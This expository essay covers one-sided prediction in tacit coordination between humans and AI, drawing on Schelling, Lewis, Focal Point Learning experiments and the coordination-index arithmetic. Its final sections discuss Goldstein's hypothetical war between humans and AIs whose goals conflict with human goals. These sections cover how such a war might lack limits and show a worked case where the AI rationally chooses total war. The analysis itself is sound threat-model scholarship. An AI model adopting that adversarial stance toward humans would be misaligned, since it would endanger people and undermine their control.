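# One-sided prediction between humans and AI as a basis for tacit coordination

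## Focal points and what it means for only one side to predict

Tacit coordination means reaching matching or compatible choices without communicating. Two friends who lose each other at a festival coordinate tacitly if they both walk back to the gate, as do two strangers who meet in a doorway and step to opposite sides. This can work because some options stand out and each person can expect the other to notice the same ones. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have studied this ability since about 1960, mostly between people. Coordination between people and AI systems introduces a less familiar case, in which one side predicts the other far better than the other can predict it.

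Suppose a driverless car has to collect a traveller from a railway station with nine exits. Her phone is dead, and she and the AI that drives the car haven't agreed where to meet. The AI has learnt from thousands of earlier pick-ups where stranded passengers go, and it predicts that she will stand under the clock at the main entrance. She doesn't know how the car chooses, so she thinks it might go to the clock, the exit with the most kerb space, or the spot where her phone last sent a signal. If she goes to the clock, as she would to meet a friend, and the car goes where the AI predicts she will be, they meet. But she may start to wonder what looks obvious to a machine and walk to the loading bay instead, in which case they meet only if the AI predicted that too.

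In one-sided prediction, the AI predicts the human's choice well, but the human cannot predict the AI's. The question is whether that is enough for the two to coordinate, and whether the human does as well as she would with a human partner.

### Why game theory leaves the choice open

The simplest setting is a pure coordination game, in which both players gain equally from matching and do not care which option they match on. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, in which two players each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers agree. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 win, and each of these is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. If both players say 37, for example, neither has a reason to switch to 50. The theory rules out the mismatches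 but gives no basis for choosing among the matches. Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2010) point out in *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination* that game theorists have ways of selecting among equilibria when the payoffs differ, but these do not apply when every match has the same payoff.

Thinking harder about the other player does not help either. A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff given what she expects the other player to do. Here, that means naming the number she expects the other to name. The other player faces the same problem, so each player's expectation depends on the other's, and the payoffs give them no reason to expect one number rather than another.

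The game's symmetry makes coordination difficult. In a table with a row for each option of one player and a column for each option of the other, every cell on the diagonal contains a 1 and every other cell contains a 0. Swapping the names "1" and "37" leaves the table unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for choosing 1 supports choosing 37 equally well. The only advice that treats all the numbers alike is to pick at random. This is also an equilibrium, because every number has the same chance of matching a partner who picks at random, but the players succeed only 1 per cent of the time.

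People do much better than that. The economist Thomas Schelling started from this observation in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) rejected the usual axiom that the labels on the options should not affect the outcome. He argued that the labels are what players have to work with, and that a theory of correct play must do at least as well as people do without the theory.

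### What Schelling's respondents did

Schelling tried a series of small puzzles on what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. In one, they would win if they all wrote down the same positive number, and two-fifths of them wrote 1. In another, each person divided $100 into two piles, A and B, and would win $100 if an unseen partner divided another $100 in the same way. There are 101 ways to do this in whole dollars, but 36 of 41 respondents split the money evenly. When the task was to meet somebody in New York with no place or hour arranged, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling suspected that respondents chose the station partly because they lived around New Haven, Connecticut.

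The number 1, the even split and the information booth are all salient, meaning that they stand out to someone for reasons other than the payoffs. A focal point is an option on which people converge because it is salient and they expect others to choose it. Salience alone is not enough, as one of Schelling's map puzzles shows. Two parachutists had to find each other using a map that showed a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. A crossroads may stand out as much as a house does, but when there are several, a person who heads for one cannot expect her partner to choose the same one.

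The difference between salience and a focal point matters a good deal when one partner is an AI. Salience concerns one mind at a time, and an AI can in principle learn what is salient to people by studying what they do. A focal point requires each side to expect the other to choose it. However much the AI learns about people, the traveller learns nothing from this about where the car will go.

### Three routes to the same choice

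A person who names a number may have picked what stands out to her, picked what she thinks will stand out to the other player, or looked for a rule that would lead both of them to the same option if both used it. These methods can give different answers. When Schelling asked people just to pick a number, most chose numbers like 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1. When they had to match one another, 1 was well ahead. His explanation was that there are too many favourite numbers, with no good way to tell which is the most favourite, whereas the positive numbers have exactly one smallest member. Both players can find the rule "take the smallest", and it leaves no doubt about the answer.

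Two theories of focal points grew out of these routes. Cognitive hierarchy theory begins with players who do not think strategically and pick whatever appeals to them. An option that appeals to many such players has primary salience. A player one level up believes that others pick this way, so her best response is to choose the option she thinks most of them will pick. That option has secondary salience. Players at higher levels respond to the levels below them. Team reasoning has no such levels, and each player instead asks which rule would benefit everyone if everyone followed it, then follows that rule.

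Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested the two theories in two experiments. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, describe two revealing cases. Dutch participants chose from Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, in which Mannheim is the odd one out. Only 17 per cent chose Mannheim when guessing what another person had picked, but 44 per cent chose it when trying to match. English participants chose from Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, and 51 per cent chose Paris when guessing and 61 per cent when trying to match. The Dutch seem to have followed a rule of picking the odd one out, while the English seem to have picked the famous option. But the two groups had different lists, so it is hard to say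 how much of the difference is due to the people and how much to the cities.

People look less skilled at coordinating in Gneezy and Rottenstreich's own experiments. Students in San Diego could earn $5 by choosing the same name as a partner from a list of three. When the names were relatively obscure (James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin), 64 per cent chose Tianjin, the only city. When the names were famous (Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai), the choices were close to even, at 33, 29 and 38 per cent. Students could have used the rule "choose the one that is different" in both games, and when another group was asked to find the one that was different, 92 per cent named Shanghai. It seems that when the options are famous, people look for the most famous one instead, even if there is no clear answer.

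All this makes one-sided prediction harder for the AI. To predict what people will choose when they are trying to match, it has to know which route they will take as well as what stands out to them. In the game with Shanghai, it has little to go on. The best single answer matches 38 per cent of the players, and the AI can do better only if it can tell one player from another.

### The coordination index

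Researchers usually measure success in these games with the coordination index, which is the probability that two people drawn at random from a group chose the same option. Let *N* be the number of people in the group and *m*ⱼ the number who chose option *j*. Then

*c* = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

The denominator counts all ordered pairs of different people, and the numerator counts the pairs that agree. Suppose ten people name a number, and six say 1, three say 7 and one says 100. The numerator is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36, the denominator is 10 × 9 = 90, and the index is 0.4. It would be 1 if everybody had said the same number and 0 if everybody had said a different number. If people choose at random among *n* options, the expected value of the index is 1/*n*.

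That last figure is the benchmark for human performance, and people usually beat it comfortably. In *Modeling and predicting individual tacit coordination ability* (Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman, 2022), 93 students assigned circles on a board to one of two squares, and each pair who made exactly the same assignments earned a point. The index was 0.71 on the first board, against 0.25 for random play, and 0.41 on the tenth, against about 0.03. But the best student matched the others about 67 per cent of the time and the worst about 2 per cent, so "what people find focal" is an average over very different players.

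The index describes a group whose members all choose in the same way. A partner who predicts their choices can match them more often than they match each other. In the earlier example, two of the ten people drawn at random agree 40 per cent of the time, but an outsider who knows that 1 is the favourite and always says 1 agrees with six of the ten. An outsider who can also identify the three people who say 7 agrees with nine. Only the outsider has to predict for this to work, provided that the ten keep choosing as they did before the outsider arrived.

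### Who knows what

Whether they do go on is partly a matter of what they know about their partner. In the station case, and in others like it, four statements lay out the knowledge on each side:

- (a) The AI predicts the human's choice.
- (b) The human does not predict the AI's choice.
- (c) The human may or may not know that the partner is an AI.
- (d) The human may or may not know that the AI predicts them.

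Statements (a) and (b) make up one-sided prediction, and both can hold to different degrees. How well the AI predicts is an empirical question. Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 language models with human players and report both striking successes and consistent failures. A human who cannot predict the AI may still expect something. If the traveller assumes that an ordinary driver is coming, she expects him to look for her under the clock. The AI sends the car there because it predicts that she will be there. She is therefore right about where the car will come, although she is wrong about who is coming and why.

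Once she knows that the driver is an AI, she loses that basis for her expectation. She may still go to the clock, out of habit or because she has no better idea. Or she may ask herself what an AI would choose, and then the AI has to predict what people think stands out to machines rather than what stands out to people.

If she also knows that the AI predicts her, she can in principle stop worrying about how it thinks. She can go where she would have gone anyway and let the car adjust. Schelling tested a similar situation in a variant of the parachute puzzle. He told player A where B had landed, told B nothing about A's position, and made sure both players knew about this difference. People in B's position mostly stayed where they were, and nearly everyone in A's position walked the whole way to B. The players could still coordinate because B's ignorance settled who had to move, and it spared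 B the walk. In another of his games, the players had to agree on a letter, and only one of them knew which letter paid the other best. The informed player mostly gave way there too.

These results are encouraging for one-sided prediction, but they rest on small, informal samples. The informed player also knew a fact, such as a position on a map or a list of prizes, whereas the AI would have to know how a person thinks. Finally, the results depend heavily on B knowing that A had this information, because a parachutist who thinks both are equally lost has no reason to stay put.

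So the answer depends on the payoffs as well as on (c) and (d). In a pure coordination game, the AI's best response to an accurate prediction is to match it, which is what the human wants. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, joint restraint is best for both players, but a player who shows restraint alone ends up worse off. An AI that correctly predicts restraint still does best to show restraint in return. The human, however, has to risk that loss without being able to predict whether the AI will show restraint. In a mixed-motive game, such as the one between the parachutists who dislike walking, both players want to agree but prefer different agreements, so it matters who adjusts to whom.

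There are three competing views of one-sided prediction. The most optimistic is that the AI can coordinate with the human just by choosing whatever option it predicts the human will find focal. This view lies behind the agent that Zuckerman and colleagues built to predict human choices and match them. A second view is that coordination fails unless the human also has reason to expect something of the AI. This worry is close to the philosopher Simon Goldstein's argument that humans and AIs may lack shared focal points. The most pessimistic view is that the better predictor will use its predictions to exploit the human, leaving them worse off than with a partner who predicts no better than another human would.

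## The view that the AI can simply adopt human focal points

The most optimistic view relies on a policy called adoption, in which the AI chooses the option it predicts the human will find focal. The traveller at the station doesn't need to understand how driverless cars choose, and nobody has to agree on a convention in advance.

One argument for this view is that in any pure coordination game, an AI that knows the most popular option and chooses it will match people at least as often as a human partner would, and usually more often. In the earlier example, an outsider who always said 1 matched the ten people more often than they matched each other.

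### Why a good predictor can beat a human partner

Suppose that a person chooses option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Two people from the same population who choose independently both land on option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ. Adding this up over all the options gives the probability that they match:

P(two humans match) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ²

This is the coordination index for a very large group. Now replace one of the two people with an AI that always picks the most popular option. It matches whenever the human picks that option, so

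P(AI and human match) = *M*, where *M* = maxᵢ *p*ᵢ

The second probability is never smaller than the first. No option is more popular than the most popular one, so *p*ᵢ ≤ *M* for every *i*. Multiplying both sides by *p*ᵢ and adding up over the options gives

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ² ≤ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*M* = *M* Σᵢ *p*ᵢ = *M*

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. The two sides are equal only if all the options people ever choose are equally popular, which includes the case where everybody chooses the same one.

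If people choose among three options with probabilities *p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), two people match with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, while an AI that always chooses the most popular option matches a person with probability 0.60. Two people match less often because either of them may choose a less popular option.

An AI that always picks the favourite can lead a human partner by at most 25 percentage points. Two people match with probability at least *M*², since *M*² is one of the terms in the sum, so the AI's lead is at most *M* − *M*², which peaks at one quarter when *M* is one half. The lead can still be large in relative terms when people agree only weakly. An AI that always said 1 would have matched the two-fifths of Schelling's respondents who wrote that number, while two respondents might have matched each other as little as 16 per cent of the time, depending on how the other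 answers were spread.

The AI's advantage in matching people comes from predicting them, and it would lose that advantage if it merely imitated them. If it chose each number as often as people do, it would match them only as often as another human would, with probability Σᵢ *p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ is the share of people who choose number *i*. It does better by choosing their most common answer every time, which a typical person doesn't do.

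The AI can do better still if it knows how different people choose, not just how the whole population does. Suppose the population in the example consists of two groups of equal size, one choosing with probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the other with probabilities (0.3, 0.55, 0.15), which average to the same (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) as before. An AI that knows its partner's group picks the first option for the first group and the second option for the second, and it matches with probability (0.9 + 0.55)/2 = 0.725. In the limit, an AI that predicts each individual's choice matches as often as its predictions are right, so 85 per cent accuracy gives an 85 per cent match rate, even if people are so divided that they rarely match each other.

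### What adoption asks of the human

The human only has to choose as she would with another person. She needs no model of the AI, because the AI does all the adjusting.

Adopting human focal points also removes the circular expectations that make these games hard for game theory. The human's choice comes from her habits of coordinating with people, so the AI can treat it as a fact to predict. Once the AI has matched her choice, neither side would gain by switching, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium even if she had no good reason to expect what the AI did.

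Two machines can coordinate more easily than a machine and a person, because one programmer can give both machines the same rule. Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster had earlier written an algorithm that let two robots meet by choosing the same object from a small set. Zuckerman and colleagues consider its high success rate unsurprising, since two agents that run the same algorithm will reach the same answer. A programmer cannot install the algorithm in a person, so a program with a human partner has to adapt to how that person chooses.

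### Focal Point Learning

Zuckerman and colleagues built Focal Point Learning, an early working method for getting an AI to adopt human focal points. They wanted an agent that could match the choice of a person it had never met, on a problem it had never seen, without a rule given to both in advance.

The obvious approach is to record many people's choices and train a program to predict them from a description of each problem. Researchers who considered this approach saw several obstacles. No formula or theory of behaviour predicts what people choose in tacit coordination games. The data are noisy because culture and recent experience affect the answers. For complicated problems, a program also needs many examples from varied sources before it can generalise to a person it knows nothing about.

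Their solution was to build in some knowledge of what people tend to notice. They adapted four rules from the earlier work on robots:

- **Firstness** favours the option that comes first in a list or lies closest.
- **Centrality** favours the option in the middle.
- **Extremeness** favours the largest, smallest, tallest or oldest option, and so on.
- **Singularity** favours an option that differs from the rest.

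Suppose two players must choose the same number from the list 15, 18, 100, 8, 13. The number 15 comes first, 100 is both in the middle and the largest, and 8 is the smallest. Singularity is harder to determine, because 13 is the only prime, 15 and 13 are the only odd numbers, and 8 and 100 are the only ones that don't have two digits. If singularity counts once for each number that has any of these features, 100 satisfies three rules, 15 and 8 satisfy two each, 13 satisfies one, and 18 satisfies none. The rules make 100 a reasonable guess, and the agent can use them to eliminate 18 even if that guess is wrong.

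The agent then replaces the raw description of each game with four numbers for each option, one for each rule, so a game with three options becomes a list of twelve numbers. In one game, played on a board of 25 squares, a program that works from the raw board has to discover from the contents of all the squares that people care about distance or unusual colours. After the recoding, those are the only things left for it to learn about, and what it learns about the nearest option also applies to boards where the nearest option is somewhere else.

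On one such board, three piles of money lay two or three steps from the players' starting square:

| Pile | Steps away | Firstness | Singularity (rarity of the square's colour) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.6875 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The other two rules did not distinguish between the piles. An agent that gives equal weight to distance and colour picks pile 1 by a narrow margin. But people may care more about distance, in which case they will mostly pick pile 2. The agent can't tell from the rules alone which pile people will pick, so it also needs data.

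It learns the weights with a classifier, a program that sorts each case into one of a fixed set of answers. Here the answer is the option the human will choose. Zuckerman and colleagues tried a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the features, and a small neural network, which adjusts numerical weights until its outputs fit the examples. The results from the two never differed by more than 3 per cent, and the main results are averages of both.

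The classifier receives information about the game but not the player, so it makes the same prediction for everyone who faces the same board. Its accuracy on a board can't exceed the share of people who choose the favourite there, so Focal Point Learning can at most reach *M*.

### The three games

In Pick the Pile, a simplified version of choosing a meeting place, players saw three identical piles of money on a 5-by-5 grid of coloured squares and had to pick the pile that most other players would pick. In Candidate Selection, they voted for one of five invented candidates, who differed in sex, age, height and profession, and a candidate won only if both partners voted for them. In Shape Matching, they marked one of seven shapes in a row, each a circle, rectangle or triangle.

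| Game | Options | Players | Partner, according to the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the Pile | 3 | More than 275 visitors to a website, who played about 3,000 boards | An unknown partner |
| Candidate Selection | 5 | 82 first-year university students | Someone picked at random from sessions in other classes |
| Shape Matching | 7 | 78 students, with ten rows each | An unknown partner with the same row |

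The students in the last two games could win money. The sample sizes are somewhat uncertain. *Using Focal Point Learning to Improve Tactic Coordination in Human-Machine Interactions* (Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein, 2007), the first account of the method, reports 250 players and up to twelve boards per player for what appears to be the same website data.

### How well the agent matched people

Zuckerman and colleagues trained each classifier on two-thirds of the recorded games and tested it on the rest. An ordinary classifier, which worked from the raw descriptions, did only about 5 to 10 per cent better than random guessing. Focal Point Learning raised the share of correct predictions by 28 percentage points in Pick the Pile, 22 in Candidate Selection and 18 in Shape Matching, an improvement of 40 to 80 per cent over the ordinary classifiers. It also did 35 per cent better than an agent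 that applied the four rules without learning from data.

The agent did best on boards where one option clearly stood out, as measured by the gap between the top two options' scores under the rules. On the Pick the Pile boards with the widest gaps, the agent matched the human choice 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent in the next group.

The researchers compared their agent with other programs and not with pairs of people, but the earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of how a second person would have done on those boards. Suppose that 78.3 per cent of people chose the favourite pile on every board in the top group, and the remaining 21.7 per cent chose between the other two piles. Two people would then have matched between 64 and 66 per cent of the time, and the agent's lead would be about 12 to 15 percentage points. This is only an estimate, because the boards surely varied,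 and the more they varied, the smaller the lead may have been.

In one of two harder tests, the agent played a changed version of Pick the Pile without any new training. The grid was now 6 by 4, and four black-and-white textures replaced the three colours. The agent's match rate fell by only around 5 per cent, to about 62 per cent of the answers from a new group of students. The agent with rules but no learning matched about 45 per cent, and the one that had learnt from raw boards did no better than guessing. This matters for adopting human focal points because the driverless car will often have to collect people from stations that were not in its training data.

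In the other test, 200 students could choose any of eight squares on a 3-by-3 grid, where each square showed a tree, grass, stones or a lake. The ordinary classifier matched the human's choice about 16 per cent of the time and Focal Point Learning about 34 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. Focal Point Learning still missed about two times in three, and the result doesn't show whether the agent predicted badly or the students disagreed with each other. If the favourite square on a typical board attracted only a third of students, no program that knew the board but not the player could have done much better.

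The scoring slightly favours the agent. When several people had played an identical game, the researchers counted the majority's choice as the right answer, so the agent could get full credit even when some players had chosen differently. This can hardly have affected Pick the Pile, which has a huge number of possible boards, but it may have helped the agent somewhat in Shape Matching, which has only 3⁷ = 2,187 possible rows.

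Focal Point Learning required someone to translate the four rules into each new game and decide, for example, which differences between candidates counted towards singularity. Language models have since replaced such hand-built features. Aharon and colleagues, who include Kraus, describe the options to a model in words and ask it to choose. The argument for adoption doesn't depend on the method, however, because the inequality holds for any AI that knows which option is most popular.

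### What a wrong picture of the population costs

If the AI is wrong about the favourite and picks some other option *k*, it matches with probability *p*ₖ, which can be lower than the rate between two people. With *p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), an AI that picks the second option matches 30 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for a human partner. If the AI is unsure which of the first two options is the favourite, it has to pick the right one about 53 per cent of the time to match as often as a human partner would.

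A grid puzzle shows how such errors can arise. Schelling asked people to tick one square in a 4-by-4 grid and told them they would win if they all ticked the same one. Of his 41 respondents, 24 ticked the upper-left corner, and nearly all the others chose squares on the diagonal running down from it. Zuckerman and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 81 first-year students who write from right to left. Of these, 40 chose the upper-left corner and 32 chose the upper-right, which had not been a focal point for Schelling's respondents.

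An AI that always ticked the upper-left corner would match 40 of the 81 students, or 49 per cent. For two students drawn at random, the two corners contribute

(40 × 39 + 32 × 31) / (81 × 80) = 2,552 / 6,480 ≈ 0.394

to the coordination index. The other nine students can raise this to 0.405 at most, so two students match about 40 per cent of the time. An AI with the right picture of this population therefore leads a human partner by about nine points.

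Suppose that the AI has learnt only from people like Schelling's respondents. It still ticks the upper-left corner, which happens to be the best choice, but it matches 49 per cent of the time, not the 59 per cent it expects. Another AI might tick the upper-right corner, reasoning that people who write from right to left will start from the right. It would match 32 of the 81 students, or 40 per cent, which is no better than another student would do. An AI that picked any other square, such as the lower-right corner, would match at most nine of the 81, or 11 per cent, far fewer than another student would.

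Even an AI that always gives the best single answer leaves some people worse off than a human partner would. The 32 students who ticked the upper-right corner would match a random fellow student about 39 per cent of the time, but would never match an AI that always ticked the upper-left. The AI's higher average comes entirely from the students who share the majority's choice. This matters little in a one-off puzzle, but it would be a serious fault in a service that people use every day.

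An AI that could tell the two groups apart would avoid this and match 72 of the 81 students, or 89 per cent.

Zuckerman and colleagues suggest that the direction of writing made the upper-right corner focal. That is plausible, but they had no group of left-to-right writers to compare with, only Schelling's results from decades earlier.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the population. The same researchers asked some students "Heads or Tails?" and others "Tails or Heads?". In the first group, 23 of 30 chose heads, but in the second only 13 of 29 did. An AI that had learnt that people say heads would match 77 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second. Two people from the second group would match each other about 49 per cent of the time, so the AI would do worse there than a human partner. To avoid this, the AI has to know how the options were presented to the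 human as well as what they were.

Better knowledge of the population can correct some of these errors. In another version of Candidate Selection, the researchers gave the candidates surnames and called the second one "Cohen", a common name in Israel, where the students lived. The share of students who voted for that candidate rose from 16 to 27 per cent. When the researchers added a small fixed bonus to the candidate's singularity score, the agent's rate of correct predictions rose by 9 per cent. But the researchers knew about the bias because they had created it, and an AI in an unfamiliar place would have to find such a bias first.

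### Whom the players thought they were matching

People also adjust their choices to their partner. In a pilot study, Zuckerman and colleagues tested Pick the Pile on 14 graduate students in computer science, who knew their partners would come from the same class. Many of them chose piles in the same row or column as the starting square, even when another pile was fewer steps away. In interviews, several explained that they worked in robotics, where turning a robot is best avoided, and that they expected their classmates to think of this too. They would have had little reason to choose this way with a stranger.

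It matters whom the players in the three main games thought they were playing with. In Candidate Selection, they believed their partners were other students. In Shape Matching, the instructions mentioned only an unknown partner, but the prizes went to the students with the highest scores, which suggests another student. The Pick the Pile website also mentioned an unknown partner, and it asked for the pile that most other players would choose. Some visitors may have suspected that their partner was a program, since the researchers had advertised the game on AI mailing lists, but the reported instructions didn't suggest this.

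The researchers compared the agent's predictions with answers that people had already given, so no one played against the agent itself. The results therefore show that a program can predict how people play with other people. That is enough for an AI to coordinate by adopting human focal points if the human doesn't know that her partner is an AI, or knows it and chooses as usual.

If she chooses differently with an AI, the probabilities *p*ᵢ change, and the most common choice may no longer be the one people favour with each other. An AI could learn the new probabilities from records of people playing with AIs, and the inequality would still hold. But the inequality guarantees only that the AI does at least as well as a second person drawn from the same population, whose choices may be very scattered. If travellers had no idea where a driverless car would go and spread themselves evenly over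 the nine exits, an AI that knew only these probabilities would find a given traveller one time in nine.

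## The view that coordination needs expectations on both sides

An AI that picks the most popular option matches people at least as often as another person would, but this helps little if people have no idea what to pick. On a more demanding view, therefore, coordination fails unless the human also has grounds to expect something of the AI. Schelling's classic account of focal points and the philosopher David Lewis's account of conventions seem to support this view, since both men explain coordination by what each side expects of the other.

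### Schelling's couple in the department store

Schelling imagined a man who loses his wife in a department store. "One does not simply predict where the other will go," he wrote, because she will go where she predicts he will go, and that depends on where she thinks he will look for her. Since each prediction depends on the other, prediction alone gives them no starting point. They need a meeting place that each recognises as obvious and is sure the other recognises too. A conspicuous sign directing separated customers to the information booth would be enough, even if the booth suited neither of them.

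As with adoption, the regress disappears if one person chooses out of habit and the other only has to know the habit. Schelling's argument therefore allows one-sided prediction, as long as the predictor's partner would make the same choice without trying to predict the predictor.

### What survives of Lewis's account

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) draws on Schelling's experiments. In Lewis's account, people solve coordination problems through expectations that fit together. A traveller and her friend both go to the clock because each expects the other to be there. People can form such expectations by replicating each other's reasoning. If the traveller knows what her friend believes and wants, and that he is reasonably rational, she can work out what he will probably do. His choice depends on what he expects her to do, so she may also have to replicate his attempt to replicate her reasoning.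 Lewis thought that people rarely get beyond about four such steps.

An AI that predicts people well can estimate what the traveller believes, what she wants and what she expects of the car, including her mistakes. She can't predict the AI in the same way, because she doesn't know how it sees the situation, what it is trying to achieve or how it reasons.

Lewis's first definition of a convention helps to show what this leaves out. A regularity in how a population handles a recurring coordination problem is a convention if

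- everyone conforms to it,
- everyone expects everyone else to conform, and
- everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do.

Suppose passengers with dead phones regularly go to the station clock, and driverless cars collect them there because the AI predicts where they will go. Everyone conforms, and everyone prefers to conform if the others do, because both sides want to meet. But only the AI expects the other side to conform, since the passengers go to the clock out of habit.

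This arrangement keeps the part of Lewis's account that later work on conventions has kept. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes that core as the idea that conventions are arbitrary solutions to coordination problems in groups, and treats his common knowledge requirements as extras. But the arrangement lacks what makes conventions last in Lewis's account, where each act of conformity gives people more reason to expect conformity, and that expectation gives them a reason to continue. The passengers have no such reason until they notice where the cars go. Most would probably notice after a few trips, so in an everyday service one-sided prediction may not stay one-sided for long.

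Lewis's explanation of salience also works differently when only one side predicts. He suggested that people may pick the salient option as a last resort, when they have no better reason to choose, or may merely expect each other to do so. If they expect it strongly enough, they will coordinate even if nobody has this tendency. With an AI that adopts human focal points, the human must actually have the tendency. A traveller who expects nothing of the AI will go to the clock only if she picks the salient option as a last resort.

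Lewis's full definition also requires common knowledge. In most later accounts, this means that everybody knows something, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, explains that Lewis's own notion concerned what people have reason to believe, whether or not they have thought it through, and that Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate. Suppose the station puts up a large sign with the words "Driverless cars stop under the clock". In Lewis's terms, the sign is a basis for common knowledge if

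- everyone has reason to believe that the sign is there,
- the sign gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe this too, and
- the sign gives everyone reason to believe that the cars stop under the clock.

To form beliefs about other people's beliefs, each person also needs reason to believe that the others share her background information and her standards for drawing conclusions from evidence. A traveller can usually assume this about another traveller, but she may doubt it about an AI. The AI may interpret the sign exactly as she does, and may know that she interprets it that way, but this doesn't help her unless she has reason to believe it. One-sided prediction therefore can't supply common knowledge, although two parties who only want to meet can often do without it.

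### Limits in war as focal points

Such expectations matter more when a mistake has serious consequences. Schelling argued that enemies who cannot or will not negotiate can still limit a war if both sides can recognise the limits without discussing them. Neither side used gas in the Second World War. A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and under what circumstances, whereas "no gas" was simple and unambiguous. In Korea, a river marked the main northern border, and the distinction between atomic and other weapons was a clearer limit than any rule about the size of atomic weapons could have been.

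Schelling tested the idea with a map puzzle. Two commanders who could not communicate each chose a line for their troops to occupy, and they avoided a clash only if the lines neither overlapped nor left a noticeable gap. Fourteen players on each side drew their lines exactly along a river on the map. The 15 who didn't use the river drew 14 different lines.

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI & Society*, January 2026) applies this idea to a conflict between humans and AIs. Goldstein considers AIs that can reason strategically, have roughly human-level power and have goals that conflict with human goals. Much weaker AIs would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain.

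Between these extremes, war is wasteful for both sides. If each has an even chance of winning everything, and the war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total, less than the half each would get from an even split. Goldstein discusses three reasons why they might fight anyway. The two sides may disagree about who would win. Humans may not trust an AI that is growing stronger to keep to today's bargain. And the two sides may lack focal points for limiting a war, so a small war could become a total one.

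Goldstein argues that borders, the protection of civilians and the presumption against nuclear weapons work as focal points because each side expects the other to respect them. That expectation often depends on symmetry between the sides. He quotes a later work in which Schelling asks whether a side that suffers a breach can respond in kind. For example, a country that bombs its enemy's cities can expect the enemy to bomb its cities in return.

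The limits that humans observe in wars with each other may not carry over to a war with AIs. If any AI system can fight, there may be no clear line between AI soldiers and AI civilians, so humans could not offer to spare AI civilians in return for the safety of their own. AIs may have no cities, farms or homes, and their data centres may be in human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing other humans. Biological weapons may not affect AIs, and nuclear weapons may threaten them no more than other weapons do, so the usual categories of weapons may be less useful as limits. The two sides would also have no Geneva convention or earlier wars with each other to guide them.

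Goldstein thinks tit for tat, the strategy of treating others as they have treated you, would fail for the same reason. To respond in kind, a side has to know which of its own actions corresponds to what the other side did.

Schelling's examples suggest that focal points don't always need symmetry. He thought that a solution that discriminates against one side may be the only one on which both sides' expectations can converge. He also cited American support for French forces in Indochina, which included material but not people. That limit on one country's contribution was clear without a matching limit on the other side. Schelling and Goldstein can both be right, since Goldstein claims only that focal points often need symmetry. But the fact that AIs have no cities doesn't by itself show that no limit can hold.

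### How much trust restraint requires

Goldstein represents the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. The human's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Human fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Human fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

He calls this a commitment problem, but the difficulty is that neither side knows what the other will do. Neither side gains by breaking a limit that the other keeps. A side that fights a total war against a restrained enemy gets a payoff of 0.3, while restraint would give it 0.4.

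Let *q* be the probability that the human gives to the AI's restraint. The human's expected payoffs are

Limited war: 0.4*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 0.4*q*

Total war: 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.2*q*

Restraint has at least as high an expected payoff as the alternative when 0.4*q* ≥ 0.1 + 0.2*q*, which means *q* ≥ 0.5. A human who maximises her expected payoff will therefore restrain herself only if she thinks the AI is at least 50% likely to do the same.

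The threshold depends on Goldstein's numbers, which are only illustrative. If the human gains *G* from restraint when the AI also shows restraint, and loses *L* when it doesn't, the probability that the AI shows restraint must be at least *L*/(*L* + *G*) for restraint to be worthwhile for her. In Goldstein's table, *G* and *L* are both 0.1, so the threshold is 0.5. If *L* were 0.9 instead, the threshold would rise to 0.9.

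Lewis gives an example with the same threshold. A player gets 3 if both choose the first option and 1 if both choose the second. She loses 26 if she alone chooses the first option and gets nothing if she alone chooses the second. Here *L* is 27 and *G* is 3, so she should choose the first option only if she is more than 90 per cent confident that her partner will too. A real war with AIs might be closer to this example than to Goldstein's table, since misplaced trust could be disastrous.

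### How a correct prediction can reproduce the failure

Suppose the human thinks there is a 30 per cent chance the AI will show restraint. For her, restraint then has an expected payoff of 0.12 and total war 0.16, so she chooses total war. The AI predicts this correctly, and its best response is also total war, which gives it 0.1 instead of 0. Each side gets a quarter of what it would have got from mutual restraint.

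The AI made no mistake, and better prediction would not have helped, because it had already predicted her choice correctly. Her distrust also proves correct, since the AI does fight a total war. If she had put the chance of the AI's restraint at 70 per cent, she would have expected 0.28 from restraint and 0.24 from total war, and so chosen restraint. The AI would have predicted that too, and both would have received 0.4. When the AI predicts perfectly and always gives its best response, the outcome depends entirely on how much she trusts it.

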